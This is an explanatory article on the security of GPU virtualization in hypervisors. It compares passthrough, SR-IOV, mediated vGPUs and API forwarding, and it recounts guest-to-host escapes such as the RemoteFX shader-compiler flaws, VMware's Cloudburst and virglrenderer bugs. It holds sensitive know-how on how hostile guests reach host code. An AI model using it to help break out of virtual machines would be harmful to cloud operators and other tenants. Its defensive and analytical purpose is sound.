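# Attack surface of virtual GPUs, SR-IOV and GPU passthrough in hypervisors

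## Three ways to give a virtual machine a GPU

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a processor built to run the same calculation on many pieces of data at once. GPUs were first built to draw images and now also do much of the arithmetic in scientific computing and machine learning. A hypervisor is software that runs several virtual machines on one physical computer and isolates them from each other. Examples include KVM, Xen, Microsoft's Hyper-V and VMware's ESXi. Each virtual machine is called a guest, and the physical machine with its hypervisor is called the host.

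Hypervisors could divide processors and memory among guests long before they could divide GPUs. In an early paper on the problem, *GPU Virtualization on VMware's Hosted I/O Architecture*, Dowty and Sugerman wrote that GPUs are hard to virtualize because they are very complicated, their makers keep the specifications secret, and the design changes with every generation. Three approaches are now established. In GPU passthrough, the hypervisor gives a guest the whole card. With SR-IOV (Single Root I/O Virtualization), a PCI Express standard, the hypervisor gives a guest a virtual function, which is a reduced interface that the card itself presents. With a mediated virtual GPU, the hypervisor keeps the card and puts host software between it and the guests.

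Bitchebe and Balmau (2025) report in *MaLV-OS* that public clouds mostly use passthrough. They trained machine-learning models on a server with eight NVIDIA V100 cards, once directly and once inside a guest, and training took 13% longer on average in the guest. But the cards were often idle, with utilization in the guest falling as low as 18%, and no other customer could use the spare capacity. Eight A100 cards rent for over $30 an hour on Amazon's cloud, so the commercial case for sharing is obvious. Sharing also changes which code and hardware a hostile guest can reach, and understanding how requires knowing what a GPU driver does.

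### What a GPU driver does

A GPU driver has two parts. *Building Tyr in Rust* (Almeida, 2025) describes this split in Tyr, a Linux driver for Arm's Mali GPUs. The larger part runs without special privileges inside each application. It implements a programming interface such as Vulkan or OpenGL and translates the application's calls into the GPU's native commands. The smaller part runs in the operating system's kernel. It powers up the device, starts its firmware, allocates GPU memory, queues work and shares the hardware among applications.

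A PCI Express device exposes its control registers as ranges of memory addresses. The kernel part of the driver first maps those ranges into its own address space. It can then set a register on the card with an ordinary write to the right address.

The kernel part also writes the GPU's page tables. Work running on the GPU uses virtual addresses, which a memory management unit (MMU) inside the GPU translates into physical addresses using these tables. *Building Tyr in Rust, part 3* (Almeida, 2026) explains that on Mali every client gets its own set of tables, and one client cannot read another's memory because its own tables don't map it. When GPU work uses an address without an entry, the MMU reports a fault and the kernel driver permanently shuts down that address space, so the application has to start again with a new one. Because the kernel driver fills in the tables, whoever controls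 the driver decides which memory GPU work can access.

A program can use CUDA, NVIDIA's programming interface, to copy a buffer from system memory to GPU memory. *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight* (Yan, Karlin and Grant, 2026) records what happens when a program requests such a copy on a machine with an NVIDIA A40 and no hypervisor.

1. The unprivileged part of the driver writes a few commands into a command buffer. They give the source address, the destination address, the length and an order to start.
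2. The driver adds an entry to a ring-shaped queue, giving the location and length of those commands.
3. It writes a channel number to a "doorbell" register on the card, which alerts the GPU to new work.
4. An engine in the GPU fetches the queue entry, reads the commands and passes them to a copy engine.
5. The copy engine pulls the data across PCI Express and stores it in GPU memory. Both addresses in the command are GPU virtual addresses, so the GPU's MMU translates them on the way.

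(Below 24 KiB the driver took a shortcut on this machine. It put the data into the command buffer itself, and the GPU's compute engine wrote it out.)

The kernel takes no part in any of the five steps. It has already set up the queue, the page tables and the mapping that lets the application ring the doorbell directly. Entering the kernel for every submission would take too long. Designers of virtual GPUs have the same problem, because each check that host software makes on a frequent operation slows the guest down.

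### DMA, the IOMMU and VFIO

The copy engine uses direct memory access (DMA), meaning it reads system memory without the CPU moving the bytes. The Linux kernel documentation's *VFIO* page calls DMA by far the most critical part of a device's interface to secure. A device with unrestricted DMA can read and overwrite the hypervisor.

The restriction comes from the input-output memory management unit (IOMMU), hardware that sits between devices and system memory. Intel's version is VT-d and AMD's is AMD-Vi. Every PCI Express request carries a requester ID, made up of the sender's bus, device and function numbers, which the IOMMU uses to select a translation table. Conventional PCI requests carried no such ID, so isolating devices on a wide scale was impossible before PCI Express, as Red Hat engineer Williamson (2014) points out in *IOMMU groups inside and out*.

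A guest's "physical" memory is made up of pages scattered around the host's memory. In an example from *VFIO* (Williamson, 2011), guest physical address 0x1000 lies at host physical address 0x12345000. Before the guest starts, the hypervisor adds this mapping, and one for every other page of the guest's memory, to the IOMMU table for the guest's device. When the device requests 0x1000, the IOMMU redirects the request to 0x12345000, so the guest's driver can keep using guest physical addresses, the only ones it has.

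Suppose this guest has only 256 MiB of memory, so its addresses end just below 0x10000000. Its administrator has learned the buffer's host address, 0x12345000, and programs the GPU to read from it. The IOMMU treats that number as a guest physical address, like any other, and refuses the request because the number lies beyond the end of the guest's memory and has no entry in the table. In a larger guest, the table would have an entry for that number, but it would point to another page of the guest's own memory. Either way, the guest has no way to specify an address that belongs to someone else.

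This holds only for requests that reach the IOMMU with an ID that identifies their sender. A PCI Express switch may route a request directly between two devices beneath it, bypassing the IOMMU, and requests from devices behind an older PCI bridge all carry the bridge's ID. Linux therefore sorts devices into IOMMU groups, the smallest sets that the platform can isolate from all other devices. On the machine in Williamson's 2014 article, a wireless adapter and a flash card reader fell into one group because the ports above them lacked Access Control Services, the PCI Express feature that lets the system turn off direct routing between devices. As a result, the host could not give the adapter to a guest while still using the card reader itself.

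VFIO is the Linux framework that combines these parts. An administrator detaches the GPU from the host's graphics driver and attaches it to a VFIO driver. The process that runs the guest, usually QEMU on KVM hosts, then has VFIO load the guest's memory map into the IOMMU and open the device. VFIO blocks this step if a host driver still controls another device in the group, with an exception for bridges and switches. A newer interface, IOMMUFD, is due to replace the older calls but keeps the rule that a group has only one DMA owner. According to Red Hat's *IOMMU Strategies and Use Cases*, VFIO exists primarily to protect the host kernel from devices that users own. Linux also offers an unsafe mode for machines without an IOMMU, and the setting that enables it has "unsafe" in its name.

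### The copy under whole-device passthrough

With passthrough, the guest runs the vendor's normal driver, and the copy works much as it does without a hypervisor. The guest's kernel driver first fills the GPU's page tables with guest physical addresses, the only physical addresses available to it. The unprivileged driver then writes the commands. The doorbell write goes straight to the card because QEMU has mapped the card's registers into the guest.

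The GPU then requests the source buffer at 0x1000. The IOMMU is the first component outside the guest's control to check the operation. It selects the table for the card's requester ID and sends the read to 0x12345000. The IOMMU doesn't check the write to GPU memory, because that write never leaves the card. No check is needed there while the guest is running, because all of the GPU's memory belongs to that guest.

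Passthrough needs only a modest amount of host code. Williamson's 2011 slides show VFIO virtualizing the PCI configuration space, the small set of registers through which an operating system identifies and sets up a device. QEMU either maps the remaining registers into the guest or traps each access and emulates it, and VFIO relays interrupts. However, the guest gets every control on the card, including those that the vendor meant only for its own driver. On some GPUs, these include the controls for starting the firmware. Almeida describes how the kernel driver for Mali GPUs copies each section of the firmware into memory and then releases the GPU's microcontroller from reset. A guest that owned such a GPU would do this itself, and could load firmware of its choosing unless the hardware verified a signature.

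### The copy under an SR-IOV virtual function

An SR-IOV card appears on the bus as several devices. The physical function is the full-featured interface, and a host driver normally controls it. Each virtual function is a smaller interface that the host can assign to a guest through VFIO, just as it would a whole card. Each virtual function has its own requester ID, so the IOMMU can use a separate table for each guest even though the guests share one chip.

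The GPU therefore reads the source of the copy the same way as before. The guest's driver rings its virtual function's doorbell, the GPU requests 0x1000 under that function's ID, and the IOMMU translates the address with its table for that guest.

With SR-IOV, GPU memory holds the buffers of several guests, and the IOMMU cannot check a write that stays on the card. The GPU's hardware and firmware therefore have to confine each guest's writes to the memory that the host's physical function driver has allocated to it. They also have to divide engine time between guests and stop one guest's leftover state from reaching the next. When a guest needs something that its virtual function cannot do alone, its driver has to send a request to the host's driver, and these requests add to the attack surface.

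A footnote in the Linux kernel documentation rates SR-IOV virtual functions as the best indicator of a "well behaved" device, since vendors design them for virtualization. That design intent is little evidence of how well a given GPU maintains its internal partitions. A separate requester ID also does not guarantee a separate IOMMU group. In a comment on Williamson's 2014 article, a reader reported a network card whose eight virtual functions were all in one group with the physical function. Williamson first suspected a port that lacked Access Control Services.

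### The copy through a mediated virtual GPU

Many GPUs have no virtual functions to assign. For these, Linux has a mediated device framework, which two NVIDIA engineers, Jia and Wankhede, describe in *VFIO Mediated devices* (2016). The vendor's driver on the host keeps control of the card and creates virtual devices, each of which appears to its guest as a separate PCI device.

Every request from the card carries the same requester ID, whichever guest caused it, so the IOMMU cannot choose a translation table by guest. A request for address 0x1000 could refer to any guest's 0x1000. Host software has to do the translation instead. The vendor's driver uses VFIO to pin the guest's page, which fixes it in place in the host's memory, and VFIO returns the corresponding host page. The driver can then give the GPU an address that leads to that page. The IOMMU may still limit which memory the card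 as a whole can access, but only the driver's bookkeeping separates one guest's pages from another's.

According to the Linux kernel documentation, any driver that has pinned pages in a range of guest memory must release them when that range is removed. If the driver released a page but left the GPU's own mapping in place, the guest's GPU work could reach memory that the host has since reassigned. Under passthrough, general VFIO code that serves every kind of device handles this cleanup, but here each vendor has to implement it correctly.

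Products differ in how much of the copy the host software sees. *Analyzing GPU Performance in Virtualized Environments* (Belkhiri and Dagenais, 2024) traces the path of a guest's request through GVT-g, Intel's mediated design for its own GPUs. The request first enters a queue for the guest's virtual GPU. GVT-g, a module in the host's kernel, then forwards it to i915, the host's ordinary Intel graphics driver, so two pieces of privileged host software handle every submission. The i915 driver queues the request again, waits for any work it depends on, and sends it to the hardware.

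NVIDIA instead gives the guest's driver direct access to the GPU for performance-critical operations, according to its *Virtual GPU Software User Guide*. For management operations, the driver goes through the Virtual GPU Manager on the host, using a paravirtualized interface (one designed for virtual machines rather than modelled on real hardware). A buffer copy presumably involves the Manager while its memory and queue are being set up, then goes directly to the GPU. NVIDIA reserves a fixed portion of GPU memory for each virtual GPU when it is created, and in the basic mode the guests take turns on the engines.

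Published classifications of this product differ. Belkhiri and Dagenais list it under SR-IOV, while Bitchebe and Balmau treat it as full virtualization in software. Both classifications have some basis, because NVIDIA also supports configurations in which the Manager runs on the host and guests receive SR-IOV virtual functions. A guest in such a configuration can target both the card's internal partitioning and the Manager's code.

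### API forwarding

With API forwarding, the guest has no direct access to the card. It sends its graphics or compute commands to the host, which runs them through its own GPU driver. Dowty and Sugerman distinguish designs by where the driver stack sits. API forwarding puts it on the host, whereas all the mechanisms above run a driver for the real GPU inside the guest.

In VMware's desktop products, the guest sees a virtual graphics card called the VMware SVGA II, which has no physical counterpart. VMware supplies a driver for it.

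1. The guest's driver places the data in a region of guest memory that it has registered with the virtual card.
2. It writes a transfer command into a queue in memory shared with the host, and it can ring a virtual doorbell if the matter is urgent.
3. A rendering thread on the host reads the command and works out which region and which graphics surface it names.
4. The thread calls OpenGL or Direct3D on the host, often passing a pointer directly into the guest's memory.
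5. The GPU vendor's driver on the host builds the real commands, and the real GPU fetches the data by DMA.

A host driver now starts the GPU's DMA, using addresses that the host chose, so an IOMMU table for the guest would serve no purpose. Protection depends entirely on host software, and this arrangement exposes more of it than any other. The code that reads the queue, the code that tracks surfaces and regions, the graphics library and the vendor's driver all process input from the guest. That input includes shaders (small programs that run on the GPU), which guests send as bytecode and the host has to translate for the real card.

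Forwarding designs differ in the interface the host gives the guest. At one extreme, the host accepts every call in a graphics interface, which is simple to build but means wrapping, in Dowty and Sugerman's words, "an extremely broad collection of entry points". At the other, it emulates a complete GPU, which has a narrower interface but is much harder to get right. VMware chose a design between the two, with its own small command set. This let a guest pause in the middle of a 3D application and resume on a host with a different GPU, but it slowed the tested applications to between 12% and 86% of their normal frame rate.

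### The attacker inside the guest

The attacker to plan for has administrator rights inside a guest. In a public cloud, anyone who rents a virtual machine gets those rights. The attacker has no account on the host and no physical access to it, but can load any code into the guest's kernel, including a replacement GPU driver.

An attacker gains the most from a guest-to-host escape, because control of the host gives control of every other guest. A cross-VM attack targets the data of one other guest, which may be in system memory or in GPU memory that the guest recently used. For some attackers, a crash is enough. On a shared card, a GPU that hangs takes down every guest using it, and a fault in a host driver can bring down the whole machine. The last goal is a foothold that outlasts the tenancy, such as altered firmware stored on the card, which could be used to attack the next customer or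 the host.

The guest's GPU driver cannot prevent any of this. It may check lengths, reject bad addresses and keep one process out of another's memory, but those checks all run in a kernel that the attacker controls. To measure performance, Yan and colleagues modified NVIDIA's open-source kernel driver so that it paused the closed-source part at each doorbell write and exposed the commands. They also wrote their own copy commands into the command buffer, added the queue entry and rang the doorbell, and the GPU carried out the copies without any CUDA call. They did this on their own machine, but an administrator of a guest with direct access to a GPU's queues can do the same inside that guest.

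The host's protections must therefore sit outside the guest, in the IOMMU, in the GPU's hardware and firmware, or in host software that treats every message from the guest as hostile. A check that exists only in the guest's driver does not protect the host, even when the same vendor wrote both the driver and the host software. Flaws in the guest's driver still matter to the guest's owner, because an intruder with an ordinary user account in the guest can exploit one to gain administrator rights there. The intruder can then attack the host just as a hostile tenant could.

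## Microsoft RemoteFX and graphics commands run on the host

API forwarding exposes more host software to guests than any other design. Microsoft used it in RemoteFX vGPU, which arrived with Windows 7 and let several Hyper-V guests share one GPU. Piotr Bania of Talos, Cisco's security research group, found that a guest could use RemoteFX vGPU to attack the host's graphics drivers. In July 2020 Microsoft disabled the feature on every version of Windows that still had it, and offered no patch.

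### From a guest's shader to a host process

A Windows program draws 3D graphics by calling Direct3D, Microsoft's graphics interface. In a RemoteFX guest, which had no driver for the real GPU, a Microsoft driver collected the program's Direct3D commands and sent them to the host. A host process named rdvgm.exe then ran them through the host's copy of Direct3D and the GPU vendor's ordinary driver.

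Shaders took the same route:

1. A program in the guest supplies a shader as bytecode, a compact format that is the same for every make of GPU.
2. RemoteFX passes the bytecode to rdvgm.exe on the host.
3. That process asks Direct3D to create the shader.
4. Direct3D hands the bytecode to the unprivileged part of the vendor's driver, a library that runs inside rdvgm.exe.
5. A compiler in the library translates the bytecode into the GPU's native instructions.

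The last step is the dangerous one. Bytecode includes the number of registers the shader uses, the sizes of its arrays and the number of the register each instruction writes to. The compiler keeps tables of these registers and arrays in ordinary memory. If it uses one of the numbers without checking it, it can read or write outside a table. An attacker who controls such a write can often take over the whole process.

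All of this happens on the host's CPU before the shader runs on the GPU. Neither the IOMMU nor the GPU's own memory management unit can prevent it, because no device has made a memory request yet.

On an ordinary PC the same flaw is much less serious. The compiler runs inside the program that supplied the shader, so a malicious program corrupts only itself and gains no new access. RemoteFX ran the same compiler, unchanged, on the host, across a security boundary from the guest program that supplied the shader.

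### Flaws in three vendors' drivers

Bania found flaws of this kind in drivers from all three major GPU makers. The early reports concerned VMware, whose virtual graphics card also forwards shaders to the host. According to *Straight outta VMware*, a 2018 conference talk by CENSUS, the rendering thread belongs to VMware's VMX process, the host process that runs a guest, and uses Direct3D 11 on a Windows 10 host. The GPU vendor's driver therefore runs inside vmware-vmx.exe, much as it did inside rdvgm.exe under RemoteFX.

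The table covers reports by Cisco Talos on NVIDIA and VMware, Cisco Talos (2019) on AMD and Munshaw (2019) on Intel, followed by later findings that used RemoteFX. CVE numbers publicly identify vulnerabilities, and one number can cover several flaws.

| Component on the host | CVE number | Bug class | Affected host process | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VMware's shader handling | CVE-2019-5521 | Out-of-bounds write | vmware-vmx.exe | VMware update |
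| NVIDIA nvwgf2umx_cfg.dll | CVE-2019-5684 | Untrusted pointer dereference | vmware-vmx.exe | NVIDIA update |
| NVIDIA nvwgf2umx_cfg.dll | CVE-2019-5685 (two flaws) | Out-of-bounds write; untrusted pointer dereference | vmware-vmx.exe | NVIDIA update |
| AMD atidxx64.dll | CVE-2019-5049 | Out-of-bounds write | vmware-vmx.exe | AMD update |
| Intel igc64.dll | CVE-2019-14574 | Out-of-bounds read | vmware-vmx.exe | Intel update |
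| Intel igc64.dll | CVE-2020-1040, -1041, -1042 | Out-of-bounds write; pointer corruption; double free | rdvgm.exe | No Intel update; Microsoft disabled RemoteFX |
| AMD atidxx64.dll | CVE-2020-6100 | Out-of-bounds write | rdvgm.exe | AMD update; Microsoft disabled RemoteFX |
| NVIDIA nvwgf2umx_cfg.dll | CVE-2020-5981 (five flaws) | Code execution through a malformed shader | rdvgm.exe | NVIDIA update |

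In an untrusted pointer dereference, the driver uses a memory address the attacker has influenced. In a double free, a program releases the same block of memory twice, which can corrupt its records of which memory is in use. The 2019 Intel flaw could only crash the host process, but most of the others could let an attacker run code in it.

The risk from VMware's own flaw depended on the host's graphics card. By itself, the flaw let a guest crash the VMX process. Cisco Talos found that on a host with an NVIDIA card, the additional flaw in NVIDIA's driver let a guest turn the crash into code execution. A guest could therefore escape from one host but not from another running the same version of VMware. SecurityWeek reported in *VMware Patches Potentially Serious Pixel Shader Vulnerabilities* that VMware issued fixes for ESXi, Workstation and Fusion.

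These attacks also need less access than the attacker described earlier has. Munshaw notes that a program in a VMware guest could trigger the Intel flaw without administrator rights. Graphics devices have to accept shaders from such programs because games and browsers supply them. An intruder with an ordinary account in a guest could therefore attack the host without first compromising the guest's kernel.

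### Why Microsoft removed the feature

Microsoft assigned six CVE numbers to vulnerabilities in RemoteFX: CVE-2020-1032, CVE-2020-1036, and CVE-2020-1040 through CVE-2020-1043 (Tenable, *CVE-2020-1036*). Microsoft's *Hyper-V RemoteFX vGPU Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2020), the advisory for one of them, describes an attacker who runs a crafted application in a guest to attack "certain third-party video drivers" on the host. Microsoft knew of no attacks at the time and rated exploitation "less likely".

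The update of 14 July 2020 disabled RemoteFX vGPU. Microsoft (2020) warned that a guest with a RemoteFX adapter would no longer start, although an administrator could still turn the feature back on. The update of 13 April 2021 removed the feature altogether. Microsoft's *KB4570006* gives both dates and advises removing the adapter from any guest that still has one.

Microsoft said it did not repair RemoteFX because the vulnerabilities were "architectural" and newer versions of Windows had already dropped the feature. It did not explain "architectural", but Bania's findings suggest the word referred to RemoteFX's reliance on drivers from AMD, Intel and NVIDIA. The faulty code was in those drivers, so Microsoft could not fix it, and any new release could bring another flaw. To make RemoteFX safe with those drivers, Microsoft would have had to check every shader thoroughly before passing it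 to a driver, or confine rdvgm.exe so tightly that an attacker who took it over would gain little.

Neither is impossible, but Microsoft had announced in October 2019 that it was stopping RemoteFX development, so any such work would have gone into a product with no future. The removal is good evidence that the design would have taken a lot of work to secure, but weaker evidence that nobody could have secured it.

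Microsoft recommended Discrete Device Assignment, its name for passthrough on Hyper-V, as the replacement. This takes the shader compiler off the host, but guests can no longer share a card. Microsoft later restored sharing with GPU partitioning, which uses SR-IOV virtual functions.

AMD released patches, but Intel declined to issue either an update or CVE numbers, according to Munshaw's *Multiple vulnerabilities in RemoteFX affects, AMD, Intel chips* (2020). The Intel flaws therefore carry only Microsoft's numbers, which apply to Hyper-V. Talos had reported one of them to Intel on 27 January 2020 and extended its disclosure deadline in April, according to Cisco Talos' *Intel IGC64.DLL shader functionality DCL_INDEXABLETEMP code execution vulnerability* (2020). Talos published the flaw on the day of Microsoft's update. It thought that guests under VMware, QEMU or VirtualBox might reach the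 same driver code, and Microsoft's update did not protect those systems.

In 2023, after the removal, Bania reported three more memory-corruption flaws in NVIDIA's shader code, all under CVE-2022-34671. As before, he triggered them from a RemoteFX guest, and the vulnerable code ran inside rdvgm.exe. Cisco Talos warned that older machines might still be using RemoteFX, and NVIDIA fixed its driver.

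### Cloudburst and VMware's virtual graphics card

On the host, the hypervisor's own code reads a guest's graphics commands before the vendor's driver handles them. A researcher had broken out of a VMware virtual machine through VMware's version of this code a decade earlier.

*Cloudburst* (Kortchinsky, 2009) examined the VMware SVGA II, the virtual card described earlier. The guest and the VMX process share the command queue and a frame buffer, which holds the pixels on the screen.

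Kortchinsky published one flaw in detail, in a command that copies a rectangle from one part of the screen to another. Its six parameters are the x and y coordinates of the source and of the destination, the width, and the height. VMware's code checked that the rectangles lay within the screen, but it treated the numbers as signed, so some very large values counted as negative and passed the checks.

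A source rectangle outside the frame buffer made the host copy its own process memory onto the guest's screen, where the guest could read it. On release versions of VMware, this exposed almost any part of the process's memory. A destination rectangle outside the frame buffer made the host overwrite its own memory. The checks on the destination were stricter, so the overwrite could reach only a few kilobytes just before the frame buffer. Kortchinsky thought it was probably not exploitable in practice.

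The complete attack used other flaws that the paper leaves out. With them, Kortchinsky reliably ran code on the host from a guest under VMware Workstation 6.5.0 and 6.5.1, on Ubuntu and Windows Vista, and under ESX Server 4.0.0. Address randomization and non-executable memory, two standard defences against memory corruption, did not stop the attack. Reading host memory helps here because it can reveal the addresses that randomization is supposed to hide.

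VMware had recently added 3D commands to the card, and these were fully available in Workstation 6.5 and ESX Server 4.0. Kortchinsky lists 29 of them, including one for defining shaders. The host checked a guest's permissions for many of the older 2D commands but for none of the 3D ones. VMware patched the vulnerability, CVE-2009-1244, in April 2009. The security company Immunity later included the attack in its commercial testing tool, according to Dark Reading's *'Cloudburst' memory-corruption exploit released with Immunity's new version of Canvas penetration testing*.

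VMware could fix Cloudburst for all its customers by correcting its own bounds check and shipping an update. The shader flaws were in compilers inside AMD and NVIDIA drivers, which VMware could not patch, so customers had to update the hypervisor and the graphics driver separately.

### What VMware's recent advisories list

VMware's owner, Broadcom, still regularly discloses guest-to-host flaws, but most recent ones with a named component are in virtual devices other than the GPU. Broadcom's *VMSA-2025-0013* (2025) covers four flaws, rated up to 9.3 out of 10 for severity, in the virtual network adapter, a storage controller and two communication channels between guests and hosts.

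Broadcom's *VMSA-2026-0006* (July 2026) reported that a guest administrator could run code on an ESX host through the VMXNET3 network adapter. Broadcom's *VMSA-2026-0007* (September 2026) reported two flaws in the desktop products, another in VMXNET3 and one in the shared-folder feature.

Broadcom's *VMSA-2026-0011* (2026), published on 24 November, lists 23 vulnerabilities in Broadcom products. Security NEXT's *「ESX」「vCenter」などVMware製品に23件の脆弱性* (2026) reports that four were critical and six important, and describes flaws in a storage filter service, a login directory and the virtual USB controller.

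Some advisories do not identify the flawed component. In February, Broadcom's *VMSA-2026-0002* (2026) described an out-of-bounds write and an out-of-bounds read in Workstation that a guest user without administrator rights could trigger, but named no component for either. The flaws could be in the graphics device, which accepts input from ordinary programs, or in other features. The recent record shows that virtual network and USB hardware deserve as much suspicion as graphics. It does not establish that the graphics device has become safe, because researchers find flaws only in the components they examine.

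The consequences of some of these flaws also depend on the VMware product. On ESXi, a sandbox restricts what the VMX process can do. CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2025-026* (2025) describes a flaw that lets a guest run code in that process. The sandbox would contain the code on ESXi, but on Workstation and Fusion the flaw could lead to code execution on the user's machine. However, for July's VMXNET3 flaw, Broadcom warned of code execution on the ESX host and mentioned no such containment.

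### virtio-gpu and its renderers

Linux hosts have the same design problem with virtio-gpu, a virtual graphics card from the virtio family of standard devices for virtual machines. QEMU and crosvm, which runs guests on ChromeOS, both support it. In its basic 2D mode, the guest draws with its own CPU and the host only copies finished pixels, so the guest supplies no shaders. For 3D, the host needs a renderer, usually the virglrenderer library, which can work at three levels.

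With VirGL, the guest's driver turns OpenGL calls into a stream of simpler commands and shaders in an intermediate format. On the host, virglrenderer decodes the stream, tracks every buffer and texture, and translates the shaders into OpenGL's shading language. The host's OpenGL driver then compiles the translated shaders. A hostile guest can therefore send malicious input to both the translator and the compiler, as well as to the code that tracks buffers and textures. A heap overflow in that tracking code, CVE-2019-18389, could let a guest run code in the QEMU process.

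With **Venus**, the guest's driver packs up Vulkan calls, and the host unpacks and repeats them. Vulkan is a lower-level interface than OpenGL, so the renderer has less to translate, but the host's Vulkan driver still compiles the guest's shaders. Vulkan drivers also do little checking, because the standard makes the application responsible for valid calls. This is acceptable when an application can harm only itself, but dangerous when the calls come from a hostile guest.

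With native contexts, the guest runs the real GPU's unprivileged driver, including the shader compiler. The guest forwards only the requests this driver would normally make to the kernel, such as allocating memory or submitting finished GPU commands, and the host's renderer passes them to the host's kernel driver. A malformed shader therefore corrupts a process inside the guest, as it would on an ordinary PC.

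Native contexts therefore address the RemoteFX problem most directly, but they make the guest less portable because it needs a driver that matches the host's GPU. The guest loses the hardware independence that VMware's designers wanted when they chose their own command set. VirGL and Venus preserve more of that independence by leaving the vendor's driver on the host.

Running any of these renderers in a separate process limits the damage from a flaw in it. An attacker who takes over a well-confined renderer still needs another flaw to control the host. crosvm normally runs its graphics device in a sandboxed process that restricts which files the device can see and which system calls it can make. QEMU can move the device into another process, and virglrenderer can use separate worker processes for Venus. In a simpler QEMU setup, the renderer shares a process with the rest of the virtual hardware,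 and the host's general restrictions on QEMU are the main barrier.

That other flaw may be in the host's GPU driver, because a renderer that uses the GPU must be able to communicate with the driver. The sandbox cannot block this access without losing hardware acceleration. A memory-corruption flaw in the driver's kernel component can give an attacker control of the whole machine. Kernel drivers are at least designed to receive requests from untrusted local programs, which is a better starting point for security than a shader compiler designed to serve the program it runs in.

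Native contexts rely even more on the kernel driver. The guest sends GPU commands it compiled itself, and a mistake in the driver's page tables could expose another guest's memory even if the renderer has no flaws.

Each guest also needs its own renderer process. If one process serves several guests, an attacker who takes it over can read all of their graphics data without leaving the sandbox. Separate processes prevent this, but a shader that never finishes can still hang the card the guests share. Neither forwarding at a lower level nor mediated passthrough removes the risk of a hang.

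## Intel GVT-g: how mediation checks what a guest does

With a mediated virtual GPU, the whole graphics driver runs in the guest, including the shader compiler that made RemoteFX dangerous. The host intervenes only in operations that could affect anything outside that guest. Intel's GVT-g is the easiest such design to study because its source code is part of the Linux kernel and Intel's engineers published papers on it.

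GVT-g began as XenGT, whose first prototype ran on Intel's Sandy Bridge processors in 2012, according to *Full GPU virtualization in mediated pass-through way*, a set of slides by the project's maintainer, Zhenyu Wang. KVM support came later, along with a rewrite for the mainline kernel. *A Full GPU Virtualization Solution with Mediated Pass-Through* (Tian, Dong and Cowperthwaite, 2014) reported that guests reached up to 95% of native speed on graphics-heavy work and that one GPU could serve seven virtual machines. Intel has since dropped GVT-g in favour of SR-IOV, but any mediated design needs some form of GVT-g's checks.

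### What the guest can reach directly

The GPUs that GVT-g supports are built into Intel's processors and have no memory of their own. They use system memory instead, finding its pages through page tables, and they read their commands from it too. According to Xen Project's *XenGT* (2014), each guest uses part of the device without the hypervisor's involvement, while software mediates the privileged operations.

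| Resource | What happens when the guest uses it |
|---|---|
| Command buffers | The guest writes them directly, and the host inspects the privileged ones at submission |
| Screen contents and other graphics memory visible to the CPU | The guest reads and writes its own share directly |
| Control registers | Each access traps to the host |
| The register that submits work | Each write traps to the host |
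| GPU page tables | The guest writes its own version, and the GPU uses a version that the host maintains |

Project ACRN's *ACRN GVT-g APIs* explains that GVT-g relies on the hypervisor to trap the guest's register accesses. The hypervisor leaves the register pages out of the guest's memory map. When the guest's driver accesses one of these pages, the virtual CPU stops and control passes to GVT-g, which looks up the register and runs its handler. Many handlers only update the virtual GPU's private copy of the register. If a guest tries to change the chip's power settings, for example, it can write a new value to that copy and read it back, but the real setting stays the same.

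According to the Linux kernel documentation, the virtual GPU has features equivalent to the physical GPU's, so the ordinary i915 driver can run in the guest. To support this, GVT-g needs handlers for many registers. Each handler is host kernel code that accepts a value chosen by the guest. A guest that corrupts memory in GVT-g is therefore attacking the host kernel, whereas under RemoteFX it would be attacking an ordinary host process.

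### Dividing graphics memory

Intel's GPUs use two kinds of address space. Each application can have a private one with its own page tables. The display hardware and the command queues use a single global address space, which the host and every guest have to share. It is 4 GiB on the later chips that GVT-g supports.

GVT-g divides the global space by address. The CPU can access only the lowest part, called the aperture, which it reaches through a window on the PCI bus. Each guest receives a slice of the aperture and a slice of the rest. The smallest standard virtual GPU gets 64 MiB of the aperture and 384 MiB of the rest.

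A graphics driver is normally designed to have the whole global address space to itself. In a GVT-g guest, i915 instead reads from the virtual GPU which slices it may use and marks all other addresses as occupied, a technique called ballooning. Global addresses are then the same in the guest as on the real chip, so GVT-g does not have to rewrite them in the guest's commands.

Ballooning saves time but provides no security, because it depends on the guest's driver. GVT-g therefore has to enforce the same limits on the host, for both page-table writes and commands.

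### A page-table entry that points outside the guest

The guest in the earlier IOMMU example has 256 MiB of memory and a page at guest physical address 0x1000. To let the GPU use that page, the guest's driver writes 0x1000 into a page-table entry. GVT-g translates the address and writes the result into a second table, the shadow page table, which is the only one the GPU uses.

Suppose a hostile driver instead writes 0x12345000, the page's address in host memory, into an entry of the global table.

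1. The global table sits in the same trapped region as the registers, so the write stops the virtual CPU. GVT-g receives the position of the entry and the value.
2. GVT-g checks whether that position falls within the guest's slices of the global space. It ignores the write if not.
3. GVT-g treats 0x12345000 as a guest physical address and asks VFIO to pin the page. This guest's memory ends just below 0x10000000, so it has no such page and the request fails.
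4. GVT-g points the shadow entry to a scratch page, a spare page that holds nothing useful.
5. If the guest's commands later use the entry, the GPU reads or writes the scratch page.

The guest gains no more than it would under passthrough, where the IOMMU refuses the same address. But the IOMMU checks every request in hardware, whereas GVT-g has to run the right code whenever a shadow entry changes.

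Private address spaces take more work to mediate because a guest keeps their page tables in ordinary memory, where writes do not normally trap. GVT-g has the hypervisor write-protect each page that holds a page table. When the guest writes to one of these pages, the write traps and GVT-g updates its shadow copy of the table.

This is slow for programs that change their page tables often. In *Boosting GPU Virtualization Performance with Hybrid Shadow Page Tables*, Dong, Xue and colleagues (2015) combined strict shadowing with a relaxed form and measured up to 13 times the performance of the original design. Multithreaded video conversion reached up to 85% of native speed. The Linux version of GVT-g similarly removes write protection from a table that changes often, then compares the table with its shadow before the next piece of work runs. The guest can alter its own copy in the meantime,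 but the GPU reads only the shadow. This shortcut is safe as long as GVT-g always makes the comparison and applies the same checks as it would to a trapped write.

### Why the IOMMU cannot separate these guests

As with other mediated GPUs, all of an Intel GPU's memory requests carry one requester ID, normally 00:02.0, so the host and every guest share one IOMMU table.

In DragonFly BSD's *KVMGT*, a copy of the code that connects GVT-g to KVM, the function that prepares a guest page for DMA pins the page and then maps it for the physical GPU. The code has no separate device for each guest that it could attach the mapping to.

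When GVT-g prepares one page for guest A and another for guest B, both pages have valid entries in the same IOMMU table. If a bug then puts the address of guest B's page into guest A's shadow table, the GPU requests the page under ID 00:02.0, the IOMMU finds a valid entry, and the request succeeds.

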